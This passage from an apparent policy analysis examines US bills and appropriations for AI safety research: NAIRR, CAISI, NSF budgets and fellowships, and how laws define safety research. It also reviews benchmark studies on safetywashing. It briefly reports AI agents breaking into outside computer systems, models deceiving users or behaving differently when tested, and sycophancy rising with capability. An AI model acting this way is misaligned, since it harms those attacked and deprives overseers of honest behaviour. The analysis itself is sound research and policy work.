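| When NSF must set up NAIRR | If its director judges the pilot successful, with no deadline | Within a year |
| Who runs it | NSF, which may pay an outside organisation to operate it | A new office in NSF, which may delegate tasks |
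| New advisory committee | No | Yes |
| How users get time | Not specified | Through an application process |
| Foreign ties | Institutions may not operate in a "foreign country of concern" | Excludes people who work for certain foreign governments |
| Software that users develop | No rule | NSF must encourage them to make it open source |
| Safety | In user training and the review of resources | Not mentioned |

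The House wording on foreign ties, read literally, might exclude all of New York University because it has a campus in China, one of the countries of concern. The exclusion would cover the engineering school that won the award on Delta. The Senate's rule applies to individuals, so it avoids this problem.

The substitute mentions safety twice, but neither provision would give safety researchers computing time. New users would receive training on subjects that include the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems. NSF would also have to review NAIRR's resources for concerns about safety, privacy and civil rights, which might lead it to test a donated model before sharing it. Under both versions, NAIRR's purposes are to advance AI research and research that uses AI, and to develop the workforce's AI skills. The substitute adds another purpose, expanding the country's capacity for AI research.

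The Senate sponsors' announcement, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), lists "safe, reliable, and trustworthy AI" first among the bill's aims, but that phrase doesn't appear in the bill. In it, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that the bill would support research on alignment and preventing loss of control over AI. It could, because researchers working on those problems could apply, but so could everyone else who works on AI.

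It is also unclear how much the Act would change in practice, because NSF has already begun turning the pilot into a lasting programme. NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to lead the operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). In August, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme for regional computing hubs. The Act's main benefit may be to make NAIRR harder for a later administration to drop. President Trump has revoked the executive order under which the pilot began, though NSF told FedScoop that the pilot was still running.

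Passing the bill would not by itself fund more chips, since neither version authorizes a specific sum. The Computing Research Association, a group of computing departments and laboratories, raised this problem with the House bill in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), warning that NSF might have to pay for NAIRR with money from its other research.

### Would it mostly speed up AI?

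People who worry about the pace of AI have a reason to be wary of the Act. Most AI researchers don't work on safety, so an open pool of computing will mostly support other work. If users divided NAIRR's computing time among topics as NSF divided its computer science grants between 2018 and 2022, about 8 per cent would go to robustness, safety or interpretability. Some of the rest would go to work that makes AI systems more powerful, and companies could use the published results.

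The usual reply is that NAIRR is too small to affect the pace of AI much. A company with 200,000 chips gains little from a university's 50,000 GPU-hours, but an interpretability group without its own cluster may gain a great deal. Many NAIRR projects apply AI to farming or medicine, which probably does little to advance the most powerful models. Supporters of the Act add that independent research is valuable in itself. Chris MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*, argues that only a handful of companies can currently afford the tools.

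This reply is mostly convincing about hardware but less so about ideas. In 2022, a group led by Stanford researchers introduced FlashAttention, a method that makes language models run faster and use less memory, and AI companies quickly adopted it. One such idea can matter more than thousands of chips. But academics have good ideas without NAIRR too, so the Act seems unlikely to speed up leading AI systems by much. The stronger complaint is that, without a reserve or a priority for safety, most of the public benefit would go to other areas.

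### How a law could reserve time for safety

The simplest method is to reserve a minimum share of computing time. If NAIRR had full use of its 1,360 newest chips, a tenth of their time would be about 1.2 million GPU-hours a year. That would cover at least eight studies the size of *Gemma Scope*, or more than 20 awards like the one to NYU. NAIRR gets only part of these machines' time, so the reserve would be smaller. Unclaimed hours could return to the general pool after a few months so the chips wouldn't sit idle.

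A minimum share would require NSF to decide which projects count as safety research, and applicants would have an incentive to apply the term too broadly. A milder option is to make safety its own focus area, separate from scientific discovery, and give it priority when two proposals are equally good. NSF could do this without a new law, and the pilot's early themed call is a precedent.

Congress could also require NSF to hold separate competitions for large awards, perhaps 200,000 GPU-hours or more over two or three years. The current one-year limit is awkward for doctoral students. For closed models, NSF could seek more contributions like OpenAI's credits and ask companies to include supervised access to a model's internals, though it couldn't require this.

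The easiest change would be to make NSF publish the computing hours used for each subject. The Senate bill already requires an annual public report on NAIRR's progress, and the substitute requires one on its performance. Adding a line on safety would take almost no work, and Congress could then see whether a reserve was needed.

### California's plan

California has a similar plan called CalCompute. SB 53, a 2025 state law on advanced AI, provides for a group of academics, labour representatives, public interest advocates and technical experts to design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. Unlike either version of the CREATE AI Act, the law makes developing safe AI part of the cluster's purpose, alongside AI that is ethical, equitable and sustainable, but it doesn't reserve a share of computing time for safety research. The design is due by January 1, 2027.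 This part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it, and building the cluster would cost far more than designing it. CalCompute doesn't yet have machines that safety researchers can apply to use, as NAIRR does.

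## Do the bills come with money, and can they pass?

The House Science Committee approved several of these bills with no votes against, but most of them contain little or no money. H.R. 9334, the bill with the safety fellowships, doesn't authorize a sum. Even if a bill does, Congress might provide much less, since it now gives NSF about half of what it has authorized. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

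### What each bill authorizes

| Bill | Money in the text | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9334 | No sum | Fellowships, training and NIST testing awards |
| H.R. 5351 | $1.055 billion a year, 2027–31 | Everything NSF does under section 5401 |
| S. 3957 | Subject to available money | Scholarships in AI and quantum computing |
| H.R. 6402 | No sum; the National Academy of Sciences would request one later | Grants for "safe AI" |
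| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027–32 | CAISI |
| S. 3952 | No sum for testbeds; other research subject to funding | Testbeds and prizes |
| S. 3809 | Minimum prizes, which donors could pay for | Prizes |
| H.R. 8516 | $10 million for one year | CAISI |
| H.R. 2385 and S. 4441 | No sum | NAIRR |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $300 million over three years | CAISI |

H.R. 5351 has by far the largest total, but that total covers so much that it is a poor guide to how much safety research would get. The other totals are all for CAISI.

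If a bill doesn't specify an amount of money, its supporters have no official figure to cite when they ask appropriators for funding. Sponsors may still leave the amount out, because omitting it gives members who want lower spending less to object to.

### How much should CAISI get?

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the next six years, or $120 million in all. At the June markup, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year. He argued that the centre would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum, Roll Call reports.

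Obernolte then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, but that it would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget too, but wanted to set it "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill".

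So both the sponsor and the chair thought $20 million was too low, but the committee approved it anyway, probably with floor votes in mind. The higher figure of $100 million a year remains in the Great American AI Act draft, as $300 million over three years.

The wording of an appropriation can matter as much as the amount. For 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion and directed it to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a website that tracks federal spending. CAISI's $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could follow both instructions and still give the centre much less.

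A larger budget for CAISI would help universities only if the centre spent some of it outside the government. If it had $100 million a year and spent a tenth on outside research, that $10 million could support about 50 projects the size of NSF's average research grant. With a budget of $20 million, a tenth could support about 10.

### Authorized and appropriated: the CHIPS and Science Act

Congress has often authorized more money for NSF than it later appropriated. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $81 billion for the agency over five years. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) gives the authorized amount for each year, and NSF lists what Congress appropriated.

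| Fiscal year | Authorized | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $8.8 billion | 53% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |

The 2023 figure includes about $1 billion of one-off extra money. The 2025 figure leaves out $234 million for construction that Congress approved and President Trump then cancelled. Over the four years, NSF received about $25.6 billion less than the Act authorized.

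Some of the missing money was for students. The Act authorized $950 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027 to fund fellowships, traineeships and scholarships in "key technology focus areas", one of which is AI. For 2025, it authorized $900 million for these areas, but NSF planned to spend only $584 million on its main fellowships and scholarships in all fields combined. The authorized fellowships could have included AI safety, but they were not fully funded.

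Earlier laws had similar results. A 2002 act authorized $9.8 billion for NSF in 2007, but Congress appropriated $5.9 billion. Apart from the 2009 economic stimulus, 2000 was the last year in which Congress gave NSF the full amount it had authorized. From 2014 to 2022, no law set an authorized total for NSF, yet its annual appropriation rose from $7.2 billion to $8.8 billion, slightly faster than inflation. This suggests that authorized sums have little influence on appropriators, although NSF might have received even less in some years without them.

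### The budget for 2027

The President has requested $3.96 billion for NSF's regular budget in 2027, less than half of the $8.75 billion the agency received for 2026. At the requested level, NSF expects to make 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800 in 2025, and to fund 7 per cent of research proposals. The number of graduate students it supports would fall from about 40,200 to 13,000.

AI would lose less than most fields. NSF's spending on it would fall by 32 per cent from the 2025 level, while the agency's total would fall by 55 per cent. But the computer science directorate, where a safety researcher would probably apply, would lose 63 per cent.

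Congress is unlikely to cut this deeply. The House appropriations subcommittee proposed $7 billion in April, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. That would be a 20 per cent cut. The full committee approved the proposal by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) from AERA, an association of education researchers.

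A general shortage of money doesn't fully explain the $1.75 billion cut to NSF in the House bill. NSF shares that bill with NASA, the Justice Department and others, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* puts the total cut at $670 million. The committee would therefore move some of NSF's money to other parts of the bill.

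The Senate's draft came out only on 12 November. It would give NSF $8.8 billion and NIST $1.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. McKenzie's (2026) *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* notes that this is a modest increase for NSF. The increase is about $50 million, or less than 1 per cent, too little to keep up with inflation.

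The two chambers might settle this as they did last year, when the House committee proposed $7 billion for 2026, the Senate committee proposed $9 billion, and the final figure was $8.75 billion. A similar compromise this time would give NSF about $8.6 billion. Widder argues that the appropriations committees kept defending NSF even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed, and the 2026 result supports this, at least for the Senate.

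The outlook for federal science as a whole is worse. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser told Congress in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science, so it is more likely to produce new materials or medicines than ways to detect a deceptive model.

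A continuing resolution funds the agencies until 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the 2027 funding levels as unsettled and still under negotiation. Another continuing resolution would particularly affect new programmes. The Congressional Research Service explains that these measures typically forbid an agency to start activities that Congress didn't fund the year before. Even if the President signed H.R. 9334 in December, NSF might be unable to launch the fellowships until Congress passed a regular appropriation.

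### What happens to a new programme in a flat budget?

If NSF's total budget doesn't grow, the money for a new programme has to come from existing ones. The largest recent example is NSF's Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP). The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $20 billion for TIP over five years and $61 billion for the rest of NSF, so the older directorates expected to grow alongside it.

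*TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026) compares the budgets for 2024 and 2026. NSF's main research account was the same in both years, at $7.18 billion. TIP's share rose from $618 million to $901 million, while the six older research directorates, including computer science, lost a combined $860 million. TIP's gain accounts for about a third of that loss, and most of the rest went to polar research, administration and programmes that cross several fields. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 per cent below its 2024 level, but all six did.

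A safety fellowship would be far smaller than TIP, but NSF would still have to find the money. Suppose it cost $10 million a year, and NSF paid for it by cutting all of the computer science directorate's AI grants by the same percentage. About 8 per cent of that grant money goes to robustness, safety or interpretability, if the Federation of American Scientists' count still holds. Existing safety projects would therefore lose about $0.8 million, and safety research would gain about $9.2 million overall. But if NSF's managers treated the fellowships as their contribution to safety and cut safety grants by $10 million, safety research would gain nothing.

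New programmes also need staff to write the call for proposals, recruit reviewers and manage the awards. NSF reportedly lost a third of its staff between January and July 2025. It could save effort by running safety fellowships alongside its existing Graduate Research Fellowships, but H.R. 9334 would have universities apply for the money, so NSF would have to run a separate competition.

Appropriators can protect a small programme by naming it in the report that accompanies their bill. Both chambers did this for NAIRR in their 2026 proposals, with $30 million in the Senate report and $25 million in the House's, even though Congress has never passed a law making NAIRR permanent. In the same report, Senate appropriators supported work on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI" but didn't attach an amount. A minimum of even $10 million for that work might have helped safety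 researchers more than an authorization without a sum. But such a minimum might not hold, since in the case of TIP, NSF's directorates fell below one that Congress had set.

### How many fellows would the money buy?

Each NSF Graduate Research Fellowship costs $53,000 a year, including $16,000 for the university, so three years of a similar safety fellowship would cost $159,000. NSF fellows can spread their three years of funding over five, according to College Help Guide, an advice site, so they can use other funding in between.

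The table shows how many complete three-year fellowships a fixed sum would fund. H.R. 9334 doesn't list research expenses for students, so the second column adds $20,000 a year for computing. The third uses a cost of $100,000 a year for a postdoc, including benefits and research expenses. Both amounts are rough assumptions.

| Total sum | Students, standard cost | Students with computing | Postdocs |
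|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 62 | 45 | 33 |
| $100 million | 628 | 456 | 333 |

These are one-off sums. If Congress provided the same amount every year, NSF could take on that many new fellows annually. The estimates leave out NSF's own running costs. Universities with high tuition would have to cover the difference or not take part.

Sixty new researchers a year would be a noticeable addition to a small field and would cost only about 0.1 per cent of NSF's budget. The larger programme would be much harder to fit in. The Graduate Research Fellowships cover all of science and engineering, and Congress gave them $285 million for 2026, down from $433 million in 2025, according to the *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) from CGS, an association of graduate schools. A safety programme with $100 million a year would be more than a third as large.

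That programme is already shrinking. The 2,500 fellows NSF chose for 2026–27 will cost about $398 million over three years, so NSF couldn't choose that many every year on $285 million. The roughly 1,500 it expects to choose under its current call would cost about $239 million, close to the $247 million the President has requested for 2027. If NSF paid for safety fellowships out of this programme, 62 new safety fellows would mean 62 fewer in other subjects. Some of those students might have studied AI safety anyway.

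### The markups of 2024 and 2026

The House Science Committee has approved most of these ideas before. On 11 September 2024 it passed nine AI bills by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records individual votes. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) lists them. Frank Lucas, then the chair, stressed that the bills didn't impose regulations. All nine lapsed when that Congress ended less than four months later.

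The committee tried again on 25 June 2026 and approved ten bills. The table pairs the bills from the two markups and lists the House Science Committee's votes.

| Subject | 2024 bill | 2026 bill | 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships in trustworthy AI | H.R. 9215 | H.R. 9334 | 35–0 |
| AI scholarships | H.R. 9402 | H.R. 5351 | 33–0 |
| NAIRR | H.R. 5077 | H.R. 2385 | 29–0 |
| An AI centre at NIST | H.R. 9497 | H.R. 9363 | 29–0 |
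| AI literacy in schools | H.R. 9211 | H.R. 5584 | 34–1 |
| AI research at more colleges | H.R. 9403 | Amendment to H.R. 5351 | Rejected |

The bills changed between the two markups. In 2024, the NIST centre's stated purpose included research on the "safety" of AI systems, but the current bill doesn't contain that word. Lucas cosponsored the plan to expand AI research beyond the top universities in 2024, but the committee voted it down as an amendment in 2026.

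The unanimous votes are good evidence that few members object to the bills, but they were unanimous partly because the committee left out disputed proposals. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026) says that Republicans rejected some Democratic proposals and barred others from consideration. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about their effects on nearby communities. Disputes like these could return on the floor.

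Lofgren hoped the full House would take up the bills before the end of the Congress. As far as public reports show, the House hasn't yet voted on any of them. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the November election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### The Senate's talks were about regulation

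Congress focused heavily on AI safety in the autumn of 2026 but gave very little attention to research funding. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer, and in September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the dangers of their companies' products. Members of Congress responded mainly with proposals to control the companies.

The main Senate negotiations were between Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws. In mid-September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the planned bill as the most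 likely route to action that year, although the senators disagreed about how far it should go.

By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. In other proposals with a similar focus, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a federal programme to evaluate and monitor AI systems, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

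Research provisions could pass as part of a large regulatory bill, but they would then depend on settling a much harder dispute. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's House draft, for example, ties CAISI and NAIRR to a three-year override of state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Science Committee supported both programmes unanimously when it considered them separately.

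### Did safety groups ask for research money?

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders about the planned AI bill, in a prominent letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They did not ask for research funding, although they included FAR.AI, which does technical safety research itself, as well as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The groups wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws.

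They described these as minimum requirements and said Congress should also consider whistleblower protections and safeguards for children. They didn't mention research grants, fellowships or computing time.

The groups may still support research funding and ask for it elsewhere, even though this letter was about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation has supported the CREATE AI Act and welcomed the AI Action Plan's call for investment in interpretability and control. The focus on regulation is also understandable, since a fellowship does nothing to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model next month. But the letter included no sum for safety research that an appropriator could weigh against hundreds of other requests, and universities have many other fields to lobby for.

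Mandatory audits would still create work for safety researchers. Auditors would need people who can design a test for deception and judge whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and few people can do this. The groups could have cited their own proposal as a reason to fund training for more of them.

### Can any of the bills still pass?

None of these bills now looks likely to pass on its own before 3 January. The committee's unanimous support suggests that the House could approve the uncontroversial ones quickly, but a single senator's objection could use up most of the few weeks left. The House and Senate also have different versions of the AI education and NAIRR bills, and would have to agree on a single version of each.

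The bills would be more likely to pass if Congress added them to the annual defence bill or a year-end spending package, as it did with the National AI Initiative Act. Short bills with no money attached are the easiest to add, which favours H.R. 9334. Its supporters might therefore get the fellowships into law this year if they accept a version that NSF has no money to carry out.

If the bills lapse, their sponsors can reintroduce them in January. The CHIPS and Science Act's authorizations for NSF run out after fiscal year 2027, and Widder expects a new law to replace them. The next Congress could include the bills in that law. A safety fellowship would benefit from being part of a bill that NSF's usual supporters already want to pass, but Congress would still need to appropriate money for it.

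## How does a law decide what counts as AI safety research?

If Congress funded one of these programmes, the law's wording would help determine which proposals were eligible. Existing bills and laws variously borrow an agency's definition of AI safety, leave the definition to a later process, or list research topics. Most of these wordings would also allow funding for research that does little to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

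Four imaginary proposals help to compare them:

- a study of when advanced AI models deceive their users
- an interpretability project that looks for the patterns inside a model that produce its answers
- a medical classifier (software that sorts scans into healthy and diseased) that makes fewer mistakes on scans from unfamiliar hospitals
- an AI system for materials discovery that predicts which new compounds would make good batteries

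Most people in the field would call the deception study and the interpretability project AI safety research. The classifier might save lives, but hospitals would pay for a more reliable product anyway. The battery project uses AI as a tool for research in another science.

### Borrowing NIST's definition

Beyond security, safety and reliability, the fellowships in H.R. 9334 rely on NIST to say which aspects of trustworthiness count. The U.S. House of Representatives text refers to section 22A of the law that governs the agency. That section, in the U.S. Code, requires NIST to define those aspects in a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

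- safety
- security and resilience
- validity and reliability
- explainability and interpretability
- accountability and transparency
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias

The interpretability project fits by name, and the classifier fits just as well under reliability. The deception study is less obvious, because none of the seven mentions deception. Safety in the framework concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment, and a model that lies about finishing a task may endanger none of these. The applicant could still argue that the study fits under transparency or reliability, and most reviewers would probably agree. The battery project doesn't fit unless the applicant rewrites it as a study of how far chemists can trust the system's predictions.

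NIST can revise the framework without asking Congress. Section 22A requires it to "periodically update" the document, and a revision is under way. In its AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would not affect any of the four projects, but a student who works on AI-generated misinformation might find the next version less helpful.

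Section 22A limits NIST's freedom by listing 12 aspects that the framework must cover, including safety, interpretability, fairness and bias. NIST can change how it describes them or add new ones, but dropping one would conflict with the statute. The ability to add aspects could also help safety researchers, since NIST could add resistance to deception much faster than Congress could pass an amendment.

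### Leaving the definition until later

H.R. 6402, the SAFE AI Research Grants bill, would have the National Academy of Sciences define "safe AI" through guiding principles and public comment. The Academy would also have to report how far existing models "incorporate some version of safe AI into their operation". It could hardly do that without first defining the term, and the phrase "some version" suggests that the drafters expected more than one definition.

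The bill's policy statement mentions reliability, which would help the classifier qualify, and "consonance with human values", which would help the deception study. It has no similar phrase for interpretability, but the Academy seems very unlikely to leave that out. The battery project doesn't obviously qualify, but the bill doesn't exclude it.

This method lets experts in the field write the definition shortly before the grants begin. Congress could also check the Academy's proposal before deciding whether to fund it. The main risk is that the definition will reflect the interests of whoever takes part in the consultation. An AI company can assign staff to write comments more easily than a university laboratory can, and it might well favour reliability research that it could use in its products.

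### Listing research topics

Section 22A also lists nine areas in which NIST may support measurement research and voluntary standards. One is the "safety and robustness" of AI systems, including control and resistance to attacks. Another is auditing, including benchmarks for "safety assurance". The deception study could qualify under either. The list includes transparency but not interpretability.

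The battery project, by contrast, qualifies because one of the nine areas is the use of AI "to improve other scientific fields and engineering". The last area is anything else that NIST's director considers critical to trustworthy AI, so even a list of topics can leave the definition to an agency.

A short list of research subjects is stricter. S. 3336, a Senate bill from December 2025, would have the Department of Homeland Security hold prize contests. According to The Lobby News, the bill's official title names only two subjects, interpretability and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). That list would exclude the battery project and most work on the classifier, but it would probably also exclude the deception study, because a model can deceive its users without being attacked.

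| Project | H.R. 9334 (NIST's definition) | H.R. 6402 (decided later) | Section 22A's list | S. 3336 (two topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in advanced models | Probably | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| Interpretability | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Medical classifier | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only if it resists attacks |
| Materials discovery | Only if reworded | Unlikely | Yes | No |

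### Why definitions fail in practice

Applicants read the definition before they write their proposals, so they can relabel existing work, which means describing it in the funder's terms without changing it. The classifier team, for example, could truthfully describe its work as "robustness in safety-critical settings" and then run the experiments it had already planned.

A reviewer will often find it hard to object when a project is labeled safety research, because there are plausible arguments on both sides. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, collects such arguments for several safety topics. For example, robustness to attack might seem separate from general ability, just as a person's resistance to poison has little to do with intelligence. But the two might also seem linked, since a self-driving car that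 copes with unusual situations is a better self-driving car. *Safetywashing* argues that only measurement can settle such disputes.

### The "safetywashing" study

Safetywashing means presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues tested how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. They worked in three steps:

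1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. It captured 71 per cent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

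A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to be less safe. The researchers treated anything under 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
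|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
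| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks rose closely with model capability, so a company could improve them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The amount of computing used in training predicted many of the scores about as well as the capability score did.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent sure. A law that listed "calibration" as a topic would cover research that used either the Brier score or root-mean-square calibration error, although the first had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy and the second only 20 per cent. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that shrinks as a highly accurate model gets still more answers right, so the score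 can improve even when calibration does not.

Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that confuse image classifiers, had a 98 per cent correlation with ordinary accuracy. For resistance to deliberately altered images, the correlation was −42 per cent. A medical classifier that copes better with unfamiliar scans may therefore just be a better classifier, but resistance to tampering is probably a separate improvement.

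The sycophancy result is relevant to the deception study because it suggests that at least one kind of dishonest behaviour gets worse as models improve. The study behind that result can't be used to classify the interpretability project, because it left out transparency research for lack of well-established benchmarks.

### How far can the study be trusted?

Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random scores would have one too. The sample is also small. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 39 per cent in either direction to pass the usual test for ruling out chance, so several of the low correlations may really be zero. Some of the high negative correlations are also uninformative. The weapons benchmark is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so models that know more in general were almost bound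 to do badly on it.

A more basic problem for lawmakers is that the study compared finished models, not research projects. If a team makes a model more honest without making it more capable, that is progress on safety, even if honesty scores tend to correlate with capability across models. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers soon stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, and cite examples from image recognition. They also list grant applications as a cause of safetywashing, because applicants want to appeal to funders. This is plausible, but they didn't examine any applications.

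### What later studies found

Researchers have since found other weaknesses in AI benchmarks. In 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and examined the problems in showing that a benchmark measures what it is meant to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent score safety only as pass or fail, regardless of severity. On such a test, a rude reply and instructions for a weapon could each count as one failure.

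*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings, and checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models similarly. Ability benchmarks generally did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For bias and for refusing harmful requests, the correlations were frequently near zero or negative. The format of a test predicted agreement better than its subject did.

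These results partly support the 2024 study. BBQ, a test of social bias that companies often report, matched reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests when Desai and colleagues scored it by accuracy. But they warn that tests may agree weakly simply because "safety" covers several different properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) likewise found three factors that explained most of the differences in results from 192 models on eight benchmarks: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

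Tests of AI agents have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The link with capability also depended on the scoring method. Rankings on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with a score that gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised.

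Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models across several agent benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored safest on AgentHarm but worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model may look safe partly because it is bad at the task. With only seven models, they had found a strong trade-off between the two benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with all 18.

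*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more on their own or are easier to attack.

Congress should therefore not define safety research as whatever raises a safety score. NSF could instead ask applicants how they would tell a safer model from one that is merely more capable. A team building a classifier for medical scans, for example, would have to show that its system detects when a scan is too unusual to judge, not just that it makes fewer mistakes. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme came close to this when it ruled out research that only improved accuracy or efficiency.

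### The case for a broad definition

Broad wording attracts more support. Groups as different as OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy endorsed the 2024 version of H.R. 9334, and the committee approved the 2026 version unanimously. The sponsors changed the bill's stated purpose between the two versions. The 2024 House description referred to "multidisciplinary and diverse teams", while the 2026 House title omits "and diverse" but keeps "safe and trustworthy". Trustworthiness seems to be a goal that members of both parties can still accept.

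A broad definition also leaves room for new ideas. The list in section 22A, which Congress wrote almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, doesn't mention deception or AI agents. If a researcher had noticed in 2023 that models behave differently during tests, a study of that behavior would have fit the list only under the catch-all clause or a generous reading of "control".

The strongest argument for a broad definition is that a missed tumour or a biased lending decision hurts someone now, while the danger from deceptive AI systems is harder to estimate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* treats AI safety as preventing or reducing harm from AI systems in general. By that standard, research on medical classifiers belongs in a safety programme as much as research on deception does.

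### The case for a narrow definition

The main argument for narrow wording is that it would direct money to neglected work. Suppose NSF spent $10 million on trustworthy AI in the same proportions as its 2018 to 2022 grants, as counted by the Federation of American Scientists. Roughly $5 million to $8 million would go to robustness, safety and interpretability, and the rest to fairness and privacy. Much of the robustness money could go to projects like the medical classifier, so research on deception might receive very little.

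DARPA's argument for AI Forge is that companies neglect work with no commercial payoff, and this applies at least partly here too. Few companies would buy a study showing that their own product misleads people, although a hospital will pay for software that misses fewer tumours.

But a short list has to be worded carefully because it can easily miss an important subject, as S. 3336 shows. A narrow programme also has fewer supporters to defend it when budgets are tight. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a broad definition for eligibility and reserve part of the money for a few named subjects, such as deception and interpretability, which NSF could update. Congress could also exclude projects whose main aim is to apply AI to another field. That would rule out the battery project, and such projects can already apply to many other programmes.

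### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

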